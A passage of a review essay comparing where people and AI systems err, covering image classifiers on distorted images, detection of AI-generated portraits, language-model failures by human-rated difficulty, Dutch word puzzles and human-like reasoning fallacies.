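On moderately distorted images, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong label. The researchers attribute these errors mostly to the image, which becomes ambiguous or suggests a particular wrong answer. With severe distortion, people still agreed to some extent, but their errors depended more on who was looking. Moderately distorted images can therefore show whether a model has difficulty where people in general do, but with severe distortion there is less of a common human pattern to match.

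Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. On moderately distorted images, convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. On severely distorted images, the transformers were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero for both blur and noise.

No model matched people's answers nearly as closely as people matched each other's. One person's mistake on a distorted image was a better guide to another person's answer than to any model's.

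The vision-language models in this study were several versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP. They are much older and more limited than the chatbots that now accept images, so the ranking shouldn't be applied to current systems. The study adds the finding that the human–machine gap remains when images are matched for human difficulty and the unrecognizable ones are removed. It doesn't independently confirm the gap, because it uses the same human data.

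### Does scale make errors more human?

Larger models have produced some of the best results on the 2021 benchmark. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) tested ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer at the time. It had the highest error consistency with people of any model up to then, and the highest *shape bias*, which is how often a model goes by shape rather than texture when the two conflict. ViT-22B chose shape 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people and about 20 to 30 percent for most earlier models.

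These results came from three versions of ViT-22B, which differed in the resolution of the images used in the final stage of training. One was the most accurate on distorted images, another came closest to people's accuracy, and the third had the highest κ. So even among nearly identical models, the most accurate one was not the one whose errors best matched people's.

Factors other than size also help. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested text-to-image models as classifiers by checking which label best accounted for a given image. It reports that Imagen, Google's image generator, had a higher κ with people than ViT-22B did, although nobody had trained it to classify anything. On cue-conflict images, the generators' errors resembled people's more than they resembled those of ordinary classifiers. Agreement with people was still substantially lower than agreement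 between people, and given the wide confidence intervals that Klein and colleagues found, the order of the top two models may not be reliable.

Shape bias, which is sometimes used as a sign that a model sees as people do, can move in the opposite direction from κ. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, gave a ResNet further training on altered images. It then relied more on shape, but its errors became less like people's. Even if a model and a person both identify objects by outline, they can have trouble with different outlines.

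Shape bias does not always increase with model size. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relationship between a vision-language model's shape bias and the size of the language model inside it. The largest models did not have the highest shape bias, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, had one of the lowest. The size of the language model may matter less for vision than the size of the part that processes the image, which is the part that grew in ViT-22B.

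### When better models are worse models of the brain

Some neuroscientists argue that AI is now moving away from biology as it improves. Linsley and colleagues (2023) argue this about the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain involved in recognizing objects, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) takes the same position more generally. Earlier work had found instead that better classifiers also gave better predictions of how neurons fire.

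This is compatible with the results for ViT-22B and Imagen because the two kinds of study measure different things. To test a network as a model of the brain, researchers check how well its internal activity predicts the activity of an animal's neurons when both are shown the same images. κ is calculated only from the final answers, so a network could match a person's errors while processing the images very differently.

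In 2020, CORnet-S had the best overall Brain-Score, largely because it predicted neural activity well, but its κ with people was no higher than ResNet-50's. Geirhos and colleagues found at most a weak relationship between κ and the Brain-Score measures.

The behavioural results are the relevant ones for predicting which images a model will get wrong. Even if models are becoming worse accounts of the visual cortex, their errors could still be increasingly limited to images that people also find hard. But the neural results weaken one argument for expecting this, which is that accurate systems must end up processing images as the brain does.

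### Vision-language models in 2026

Current chatbots can discuss an image in ordinary language, so they are harder to compare with people than a classifier with 16 labels is. Two studies from 2026 include recent models, but both use coarser comparisons than κ.

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared image descriptions by nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Half of the 200 images were everyday scenes from a standard dataset, and half were film stills in which people interact in complicated ways. For each image, 20 people wrote a description and another group voted for the best one. The researchers measured how close in meaning each model's description was to the winning one.

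On the film stills, the four oldest models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. One still showed a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse gave him an injection. The 2017 model described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." This is an alien failure, since hardly anyone would miss the injection. The five newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best human descriptions on both kinds of image. They seldom overlooked important objects, misnamed them or invented new ones. They did about as well on 100 further images that had never been online, so they probably weren't just remembering the film stills.

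Only one kind of error remained common, which Murlidaran and Eckstein call *spatial dependence*. They covered a third of each image at a time and checked how much the description changed. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions a lot but not the model's, the two were relying on different parts of the image. This is more a difference in method than a mistake, because the model's description may still be right. The measurement is also noisy, since each comparison uses only three covered regions.

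The study is good evidence that alien failures in describing scenes have become much rarer. It doesn't show whether the few remaining mistakes are on scenes that people also find hard to interpret. The number of alien failures can fall while their share of all errors rises, as with the invented model B.

The other study used a task that many people find difficult. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits. A third were real photographs, and the rest were versions of the same faces generated by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. For comparison, 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits without a time limit. They were right 85 percent of the time on average, and those in their twenties were right 88.5 percent of the time.

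None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 was clearly better than young adults. Of five models released by July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6 percent in the main run but averaged about 92 percent in five more runs with different example images. The percentages for the main run can be converted into numbers of errors:

| | Real photographs (66) | ChatGPT-4o portraits (66) | Imagen 3 portraits (66) |
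|---|---|---|---|
| People's error rate | 14% | 20% | 11% |
| Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 (2%) | 13 (20%) | 4 (6%) |
| Errors by Claude Fable 5 | 15 (23%) | 0 | 0 |

The two best models made a similar number of errors but can have had at most one in common, so the κ between them is slightly negative. In 2020, by contrast, all the networks tended to fail on the same images.

The reason seems to be that the models differ in how readily they label a portrait as AI-generated. Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also labeled 15 real people as fake. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mislabeled a real person but missed more fakes. Some other models were far more extreme. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87 percent of the portraits, while Llama 4 Maverick caught only 9 percent of those made by ChatGPT-4o. People of all ages showed little bias toward either answer.

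A bias like this affects which images a model gets wrong, regardless of how hard each image is for people. A model biased toward answering "AI" may mislabel a real photograph that nearly everyone recognizes as real. Such errors differ from human ones, but they are predictable once someone has measured the bias. In the main run, every "real" verdict from Claude Fable 5 was correct, so only its "AI" verdicts needed checking.

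People found the ChatGPT-4o portraits harder to detect than the Imagen 3 ones, and so did 15 of the 19 models, which suggests some shared difficulty. Kim and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends largely on the images and carries over from people to machines. Two generators are weak evidence for that, because a model whose errors were unrelated to people's would still have a 50 percent chance of ranking them in the same order. The result also doesn't show whether people and models missed the same portraits from each generator.

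The models' answers were also unstable. Each model saw four labelled examples before the test, and the researchers repeated the test with different examples. Over six runs, on average, about one answer in four changed at least once. GPT-5.5 changed about 9 percent of its answers even when the examples stayed the same. This limits how closely a model's errors could match a person's, because the model itself makes somewhat different errors from one run to the next.

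### Were the images hard, or only brief?

In the 2020 and 2021 laboratory studies, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. In the 2021 study, a noise pattern then followed to interrupt further processing. An image could therefore count as hard because people had too little time to look at it properly. This objection also applies to the results of Klein and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who used the same data.

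The time limit was meant to make the comparison fairer to the networks. Most of them process an image in a single pass from input to answer, whereas the brain can keep working on what it has seen. A brief glimpse keeps people closer to a single pass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so they say the best models exceed human "feedforward" performance, meaning what people can do in that first pass.

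The experiment meets several of the conditions Firestone proposed in 2020 for a fair comparison. People and models chose from the same 16 categories, so neither had to guess which label the researchers wanted. The images were small and appeared at the centre of the screen, where people's vision would be sharpest. These conditions suit Firestone's question of whether people and machines have similar underlying abilities.

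They are less suited to deciding which outputs to check. A radiologist or a content moderator can look at an image for as long as necessary, so an image is hard for them only if it remains hard after a proper look. Some of the images that people missed in the laboratory would probably be easy with more time. If a model fails on one of these, κ counts the failure as human-like, although a reviewer with a few seconds to look would find it obvious.

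People can do much better when they have more time to look. Klein and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ollikka and colleagues whose title gives its main finding: *Humans beat deep networks at recognizing objects in unusual poses, given enough time*. For example, an upside-down chair may be hard to recognize in a fifth of a second but easy in two seconds. This suggests that the 2021 accuracy results overstate how far models had overtaken people, at least for images that are easier to recognize with a longer look.

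The time limit's effect on κ is harder to determine. If everyone missed the images that need a second look, the limit would have increased agreement between people, and this would explain part of the human–machine gap. But short exposures also cause random misses, when someone blinks or looks away, and these reduce agreement. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to show the same distorted images without a time limit and calculate κ again.

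The objection doesn't apply to the two 2026 studies of newer models. Adults in the portrait study could take as long as they liked, and GPT-5.6 Sol still beat the average for people in their twenties. It also doesn't apply to the ImageNet review by Vasudevan and colleagues, whose panel could study each photograph at length and still judged many of the classifiers' mistakes to be obvious.

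## Do stronger language models fail on the questions people find hard?

Language models generally do worse on questions that people consider harder. Researchers disagree about whether stronger models become dependable on easy questions or keep making errors on them while improving on hard ones.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied this question in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by the open research project BigScience. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text, while others were trained further to follow instructions, often with feedback from people. LLaMA and BLOOM include pairs of models that differ only in this further training, which helped the researchers separate its effects from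 those of size.

### How the 2024 study measured difficulty

The models answered questions of five kinds:

| Task | What the model had to do | Questions | Basis for the difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Places | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
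| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transformations | Reformat or edit information, such as a schedule | 730 | Amount of text and of change needed |

Zhou and colleagues put the tasks on one scale by asking people recruited online, mostly non-experts, how likely they thought others were to fail. A task's score is the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97.

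These scores reflect expectations, so a question can score high because it looks hard even if most people would get it right. That is a drawback for measuring what people can do, but expectations are useful for deciding which answers to check, since people have to decide that before they know who would fail.

The researchers asked the models each question in 15 phrasings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They classified each answer as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", a category that includes refusals, excuses and text that doesn't answer the question.

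### Better on hard questions, still wrong on easy ones

The models succeeded less often on questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high for every combination of model and task except BLOOM on addition. People's sense of what is hard was therefore a useful guide to where these models would fail.

GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right on any task, once the researchers adjusted the science scores for guessing. The only clear exception they found to this pattern of errors on easy questions was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on the easier science questions.

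"Easiest" is relative to each task, though. One example in the question set about places asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, and even that scores 92. Some of the failures on that task's easiest questions may be on ones that most people would also get wrong, so they aren't necessarily unexpected. The failures on short anagrams are better evidence that models fail in ways people would not expect.

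Zhou and colleagues also measured how sharply each model's success dropped as difficulty rose. A model scores best if it gets every question right up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, because a user who knows that level can tell when to trust the model. Instruction-tuned models scored worse than raw ones, even though they were right more often.

Part of that result could be a side effect of models improving. Suppose one model correctly answers 90 percent of the easiest questions and 10 percent of the hardest, and its successor answers 95 and 80 percent. The successor does better on both, but its success rate falls less steeply as questions get harder, so it would probably get a lower score. The stronger evidence against the newer models is that they still made many errors on easy questions.

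The researchers suggest two causes. The first is that developers have added harder material to the training data and want high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting every easy question right. The second is that training on human feedback has tended to penalize answers that hedge.

That second cause fits another of their results. Raw models often produced text that nobody would mistake for an answer. Instruction-tuned models avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none, but many of their answers were plausible and wrong. Avoidance also hardly rose with difficulty, so wrong answers became more common as questions got harder. If these models had declined the hard questions they couldn't answer, a larger share of their wrong answers would have been on easy questions.

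The phrasing of a question also mattered. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who finds that a model can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", and then gets the right answer by typing "3913 + 92 =". Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to such changes, but not immune to them. Some phrasings that worked well on hard questions led to more errors on easy ones.

Later models can still be inconsistent in this way. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested instructions that set the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 scored 96 percent on the usual measure but 88 percent on a stricter one that requires consistent success on closely related prompts. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83 and 40 percent.

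### Whether people caught the wrong answers

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to label each one correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous outcome was for someone to accept a wrong answer as correct.

A safe region would be a range of difficulty in which models rarely err and people notice when they do. The researchers found one only in addition, where it covered easy problems, and in anagrams, where it covered a wider range of difficulty. Answers to both are simple to check. Someone who could never unscramble a sixteen-letter word can still check whether a proposed solution uses the same letters. But checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea takes about as much knowledge as answering the question.

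People recognized hard questions as hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them. The models made more errors on harder questions, but people did not reject those answers more often. So even when difficulty is a good warning sign, people may not act on it. Most participants were non-experts, and a specialist checking answers in their own field might do better.

### Dutch word puzzles and the models of 2026

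The newest models in that study date from 2023, and none used the long intermediate reasoning that is now common. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that such failures still occurred in 2024, but not how often.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide item-level results for much stronger models. Their test consists of Dutch word puzzles with three clues, each of which points to a different meaning of the same word. One puzzle describes a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the drink, and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

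Nine native speakers answered the 200 test puzzles, with three attempts per puzzle, and were right 54 percent of the time. Each model saw every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time, for a total of 1,200 answers. The published accuracies can be converted into numbers of errors:

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Errors by GPT-4.1 | Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning |
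|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 177 (69%) | 138 (53%) | 71 (28%) |
| One | 47 | 141 (50%) | 103 (37%) | 27 (10%) |
| Two | 53 | 100 (31%) | 77 (24%) | 21 (7%) |
| All three | 57 | 72 (21%) | 43 (13%) | 16 (5%) |
| All puzzles | 200 | 490 (41%) | 361 (30%) | 135 (11%) |

In all three columns, the order of difficulty matches the order for people. The strongest model's errors are also more concentrated on the hardest puzzles. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, made 36 percent of its errors on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, from July 2026, made 53 percent of its errors on those puzzles. The share of errors on puzzles that all three people solved fell slightly, from 15 to 12 percent.

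Between GPT-4.1 and Sol, errors on the easiest puzzles fell by a factor of 4.5, while errors on the hardest fell by a factor of 2.5. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented model B, whose errors moved towards easy cases as it improved.

Measured in percentage points, the same figures show more progress on hard questions than on easy ones. Sol's accuracy was 41 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the hardest puzzles and 16 points higher on the easiest, where GPT-4.1 was already right 79 percent of the time. Gains in percentage points are almost bound to be larger where there is more room to improve, so comparing the factors by which errors shrank is a better way to find out where the remaining errors fall.

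In one study, GPT-4 showed no clear improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo on easy questions, whereas in the other, Sol made less than a quarter of GPT-4.1's errors on the puzzles that everyone solved. It isn't possible to say how much of this difference is due to better models and how much to the different task.

There are several reasons not to lean too heavily on the Dutch result:

- Three people are a small sample. A puzzle that half of all Dutch speakers can solve still has a one in eight chance of defeating all three, and the same chance of being solved by all three. This blurs the groups, so the real relationship with human difficulty may be stronger than the table suggests.
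- Sol's 16 errors on the easiest puzzles include repeated attempts at the same puzzles, and could come from as few as three of them.
- The test has few puzzles that are trivial for people. A model could do well here and still fail on questions that nobody would think to include in a puzzle collection.

Van Noord and Voors also found that puzzles with common answers were easier for both models and people. The correlation between the answer's frequency in Dutch news text and success was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Puzzles whose answer had more meanings listed on Wikipedia were also easier for both, while the length of the clues hardly mattered. This fits the argument that models share human difficulties partly because they learn from human writing, since both models and people have had little chance to learn a word that people rarely use.

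Sol fails most often on the puzzles that none of the three people solved, but it was still right 72.5 percent of the time on them. Someone who expected Sol to fail wherever people do would therefore be wrong most of the time. Van Noord and Voors inspected these puzzles and couldn't find a single cause.

People and models also differed in whether they attempted an answer. The highest-scoring person to take the whole test had 79 puzzles initially marked wrong, 47 of which they had left blank. In one run, Sol had 28 puzzles initially marked wrong and gave no answer to 7 of them, because it reached its text limit while still reasoning. Three of its other answers turned out to be valid alternatives. The person's blanks at least show which puzzles need another look, whereas most of Sol's errors were wrong answers with nothing to flag them.

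### Why a correlation can fall while errors become more human

The item difficulty correlation can be misleading for a model that is nearly always right. In the Dutch data, the correlation between how many people solved a puzzle and whether the model got it right on a single attempt is about 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.24 for Sol with maximum reasoning. It is lower for Sol, even though a larger share of Sol's errors are on the hardest puzzles, because Sol gets most puzzles right at every level of difficulty.

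The correlation also depends on how widely the puzzles vary in difficulty. Without the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, it drops to about 0.25 for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for Sol. A researcher who saw only the remaining puzzles might conclude that Sol's errors had almost nothing to do with human difficulty.

Test designers routinely select questions in ways that narrow the range of difficulty. Van Noord and Voors removed puzzles with obscure clues and puzzles that one or two clues gave away. This improved the puzzle collection, but it removed items from both ends of the difficulty range, where agreement between people and models is likely to be clearest. A test with only competition problems or graduate-level questions has an even narrower range. A low correlation between human difficulty and model failure on such a test is weak evidence that models would fail at random on ordinary work.

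### Shared difficulty between tasks is a different thing

Some studies correlate human and model scores across whole tasks instead of individual items. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a text, ranking documents by relevance and judging how similar two sentences are. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52, and for individual models it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

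Models tended to score well on the tasks on which people scored well. This doesn't show that models and people failed on the same items. The result might help someone decide which kinds of work to give a model, but it wouldn't help them decide which of its answers to check.

Faulty labels may also account for some of the agreement. On a task of naming the emotion in a short text, people matched the official label 46 percent of the time and GPT-5 matched it 38 percent of the time. One text, by someone who feels "very cheated" because their partner spends hours gaming, is labeled "joy". People and models are both likely to miss such an item, but only because the answer key is wrong. Without the emotion task, GPT-5's correlation with people falls from 0.47 to about 0.38.

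The scores are rough because each task had only 20 to 50 items and one or two human annotators, who were among the researchers. The tasks also used different measures, such as accuracy for labelling and correlation for similarity, so a task's rank depends partly on which measure it used.

The lower correlations that LeGris and colleagues found on the ARC grid puzzles are for individual items, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.52.

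### Difficulty for models

In mathematics, researchers sometimes define difficulty by what models get wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, gave 2,000 advanced mathematics questions to 35 language models and estimated the difficulty of each question from the results. They used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a solver with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly is

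P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. The formula gives each question a single difficulty for all solvers, so it works well only if they find roughly the same questions hard.

To test the fit, Li and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the formula gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct about 90 percent of the time. Some of that success comes from knowing which models are strong, because their accuracies ranged from 13 to 95 percent. But the result is consistent with a substantial set of questions being hard for models in general.

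Li and colleagues say their measure describes difficulty for models, not the mental effort a person would need, so people may not find those questions hard. The measure also doesn't test whether a model can predict which questions people will struggle with. A model might solve a problem but fail to predict that most students would get it wrong.

One of their experiments suggests a source of difficulty that people may not share. They collected rewritten competition questions in which the changes were only superficial, such as new wording, irrelevant details or different numbers. Ten models then answered both versions:

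| Difficulty of the original for models | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy on the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 69% |
| Medium | 69% | 56% |
| Hard | 63% | 44% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models were fragile, since the reasoning required had stayed the same. If people would have found the new versions no harder, the extra errors are the kind Zhou and colleagues warned about, where a small change in wording makes a model fail at something it had got right. But Li and colleagues assumed this without testing it on people, and irrelevant details and awkward numbers cause students to make mistakes too. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only seven or eight questions, too few to compare the three levels with confidence.

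The strongest models' scores fell less than a weaker model's when competition questions were rewritten. On a set of 30 rewritten questions, some with deeper changes, GPT-5 got 26 right, compared with 28 of the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 27 right on both versions. Llama 4 Scout, the weaker model, fell from nine to one.

### Errors near the top of the scale

Models now answer most questions on professional exams correctly, so these exams can show which kinds of questions they still get wrong. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that all five models scored close to the maximum. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that require Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability in light of new evidence) and in areas where scientific knowledge is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers.

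This counts against the strong form of Schneier and Sanders' claim, that AI errors do not cluster around particular topics. The errors here clustered around two topics, and a genetics teacher would probably have expected both to be hard. The result is weaker evidence that models fail where people do. If "hardest" means the questions that the most models got wrong, we would expect several models to fail on them together. Testing geneticists or students on the same questions would show whether people fail on them too.

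### Predictable errors need not be human ones

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Zhou and other researchers rate each question on several scales of demand that a person can understand, rather than giving it a single difficulty. They use these ratings to predict whether a model will succeed.

A single difficulty score can hide why a model failed. A question might be hard because it requires specialist knowledge or because it takes many steps. If these were rated separately, a user could learn that a particular model handles specialist knowledge well but makes mistakes over many steps, and check those steps more carefully.

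However, predicting a model's failures from the ratings would not show that people and models find the same questions hard. Adding two forty-digit numbers, for example, takes many steps but almost no knowledge. The ratings could correctly predict that a model will fail at this even if a patient person with a pencil would succeed. To support the claim that difficulty is shared, the ratings would also have to predict human failures, with each scale given roughly the same weight as it has for models.

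## When a language model is wrong, does it make the mistake a person would make?

People and models tended to fail on different ARC grid puzzles but often made similar mistakes. Similarly, two pupils taking a subtraction test might both forget to borrow, one on question 3 and the other on question 7. A teacher would have to read their working to see that they made the same mistake, because they got different questions wrong.

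Psychologists have collected typical human errors for decades, and early tests of language models borrowed from them.

### Traps that caught GPT-3 but not GPT-4

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 puzzles of this sort to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. The puzzles were new variants, so a model couldn't simply recall a published answer. The researchers sorted the responses into correct answers, "intuitive" errors (the answer that the trap invites) and other errors. The last column below follows from their percentages:

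| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error | Intuitive share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The human mistake appeared as models grew, then disappeared. Smaller models mostly failed to understand the puzzle. GPT-3-davinci-003 understood it well enough to make the mistake people make, and did so more often than they do. ChatGPT-4 never made that mistake, and its few errors (about six) were of other kinds.

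Questions with a false assumption gave a similar result. One example was where whales have their gills, although whales have none. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72 percent of these questions, even though follow-up questions showed that it had the relevant information. ChatGPT-4 detected the false assumption in 88 percent of them.

The amount of reasoning the models wrote out affected both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent of responses, and its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent. Other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent because the model often planned or carried out the algebra badly, so its mistakes became less like people's.

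The researchers told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, which left it no room to reason. Its accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its intuitive errors rose from zero to 10 percent. About five in six of its errors were then the intuitive ones people make.

People's beliefs can also make them reason badly. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds valid because the conclusion is true, but the same argument would prove that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. People reason more reliably when the subject matter supports the logical answer, which psychologists call a *content effect*. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that language models show the same effect.

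*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports, however, that most of the wrong answers in its tests did not come from a known human bias. GPT-3.5 gave biased answers more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7 percent of cases. GPT-4 had the highest share of human-like responses, at 73.3 percent, but that figure includes correct answers with sound reasoning.

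*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On questions about word frequency, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But only ChatGPT in Russian showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief. In every other condition, the models did better than people. A model that shares one human bias therefore may not share another.

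### Mary's ace, John's queen and Sally's king

A model may have learned to recognize well-known types of trap, since developers know them too. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) instead used a theory of human reasoning to generate new problems and predict the mistake people would make on each.

They illustrate the theory with a card problem:

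- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60 percent of people say yes, but it doesn't follow that Mary has an ace. Suppose John has a queen, Peter has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. Both statements are still true, the first because its second half is true and the second because Sally has a king.

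The *erotetic theory of reasoning* (from the Greek for "question") explains the mistake as follows. People treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers, which the theory calls alternatives:

1. The reasoner keeps both alternatives in mind: Mary's ace with somebody's king, or John's queen with somebody's jack.
2. The news about Sally arrives. It mentions a king, which matches the first alternative and has nothing in common with the second.
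3. The reasoner treats the match as an answer to the question, keeps the first alternative and drops the second.
4. Only Mary's ace and the king are left, so the reasoner concludes that Mary has an ace.

The error is in the third step. Sally's king fits the first alternative but doesn't rule out the second. Dropping alternatives that don't match new information is efficient and often harmless, which may be why people do it. They can recover the dropped alternative by asking another question, such as whether John could have the queen while Sally has her king. In the theory, a reasoner who asks enough such questions will reach the logically correct answer.

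### What 38 models concluded

Richardson and colleagues started from textbook examples and changed them at random, for instance by adding a condition or a negation. They kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would draw a definite and fallacious conclusion from it. After removing 17 faulty problems, they had 383 left.

They then worded the problems using twelve mostly fictional settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory or a newly discovered planetary system. This reduces content effects, because a model can't use real-world beliefs about whether cosmic dust is "time-bending". They ended each problem by asking what, if anything, followed, and told the model that the answer might be nothing.

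The 38 models ranged from small ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest in early 2025. The researchers measured each model's capability by its Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. For each model, they calculated the fraction of its wrong answers that were the predicted fallacies.

That fraction tended to be higher for models with higher ratings (rank correlation ρ = 0.36), but accuracy was almost unrelated to the rating. The models' average accuracy was 40.6 percent, with individual scores ranging from 18.6 to 91.7 percent.

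Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed one such fallacy when given two premises. The first was that moon 2 is either visible to the naked eye or not, which is true of any moon. The second was that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. The model wrongly concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicted. It apparently took the repeated mention of moon 2 as support and ignored the asteroid.

A correlation of 0.36 is modest, since differences in rating account for only about 13 percent of the variation in the models' ranks. Statistics elsewhere in the paper imply that o1-mini committed only 2 of the predicted fallacies in total, while GPT-4.5 committed 25 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed 110. All three had high ratings, so the rating is a poor guide to how many human-like fallacies a particular model will commit. The correlation with estimated training computation was higher (0.49), but only 19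 models had such an estimate.

The result is also about the mix of errors, not their number. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rating and how often it committed the fallacies overall.

The flat accuracy is hard to interpret. An answer counted as correct if it followed logically from the premises, and in a published example, the answer that nothing definite followed was counted as correct. A cautious model could therefore score well without much skill in logic, while a stronger model that offered more conclusions could get some of them wrong.

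Every problem had a tempting fallacy, so the results don't show how often models reason this way in ordinary use. The researchers didn't give these problems to people, so "human-like" means that the theory predicts the error. The theory has done well on problems like the card game, but it is less certain that many people would fall for the one about moon 2.

The models also had little chance to reason before answering. The published prompts include an instruction to answer immediately, and models with a separate reasoning stage had at most 2,400 tokens for it. This may explain why the share of errors that match human mistakes rises with capability in this study, while in the bat-and-ball puzzles it fell to zero with ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning on those puzzles, and when it couldn't do so, most of its errors were again the ones people make. The two studies are consistent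 if strong models make human mistakes mainly when they have to answer quickly.

Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises. The order makes no logical difference, but people sometimes avoid a fallacy when they hear the premises in reverse. The models often did too. With the order reversed, GPT-4.5 gave a logically correct answer on 68 percent of the problems where it had originally committed a fallacy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 65 percent. The effect was statistically significant for most models.

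Some of that improvement might have happened without the new order. The percentages cover only problems that the model had got wrong, so any change in its answers could only help. In the published example, the setting also changed, from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. A control run with the original order and a new setting would show how much of the effect comes from the order.

### Rebuilding wrong answers as short programs

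Researchers who start from a theory can identify only the mistakes it predicts. LeGris and colleagues instead started from the wrong answers to ARC grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Their data came from over 1,700 people, Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

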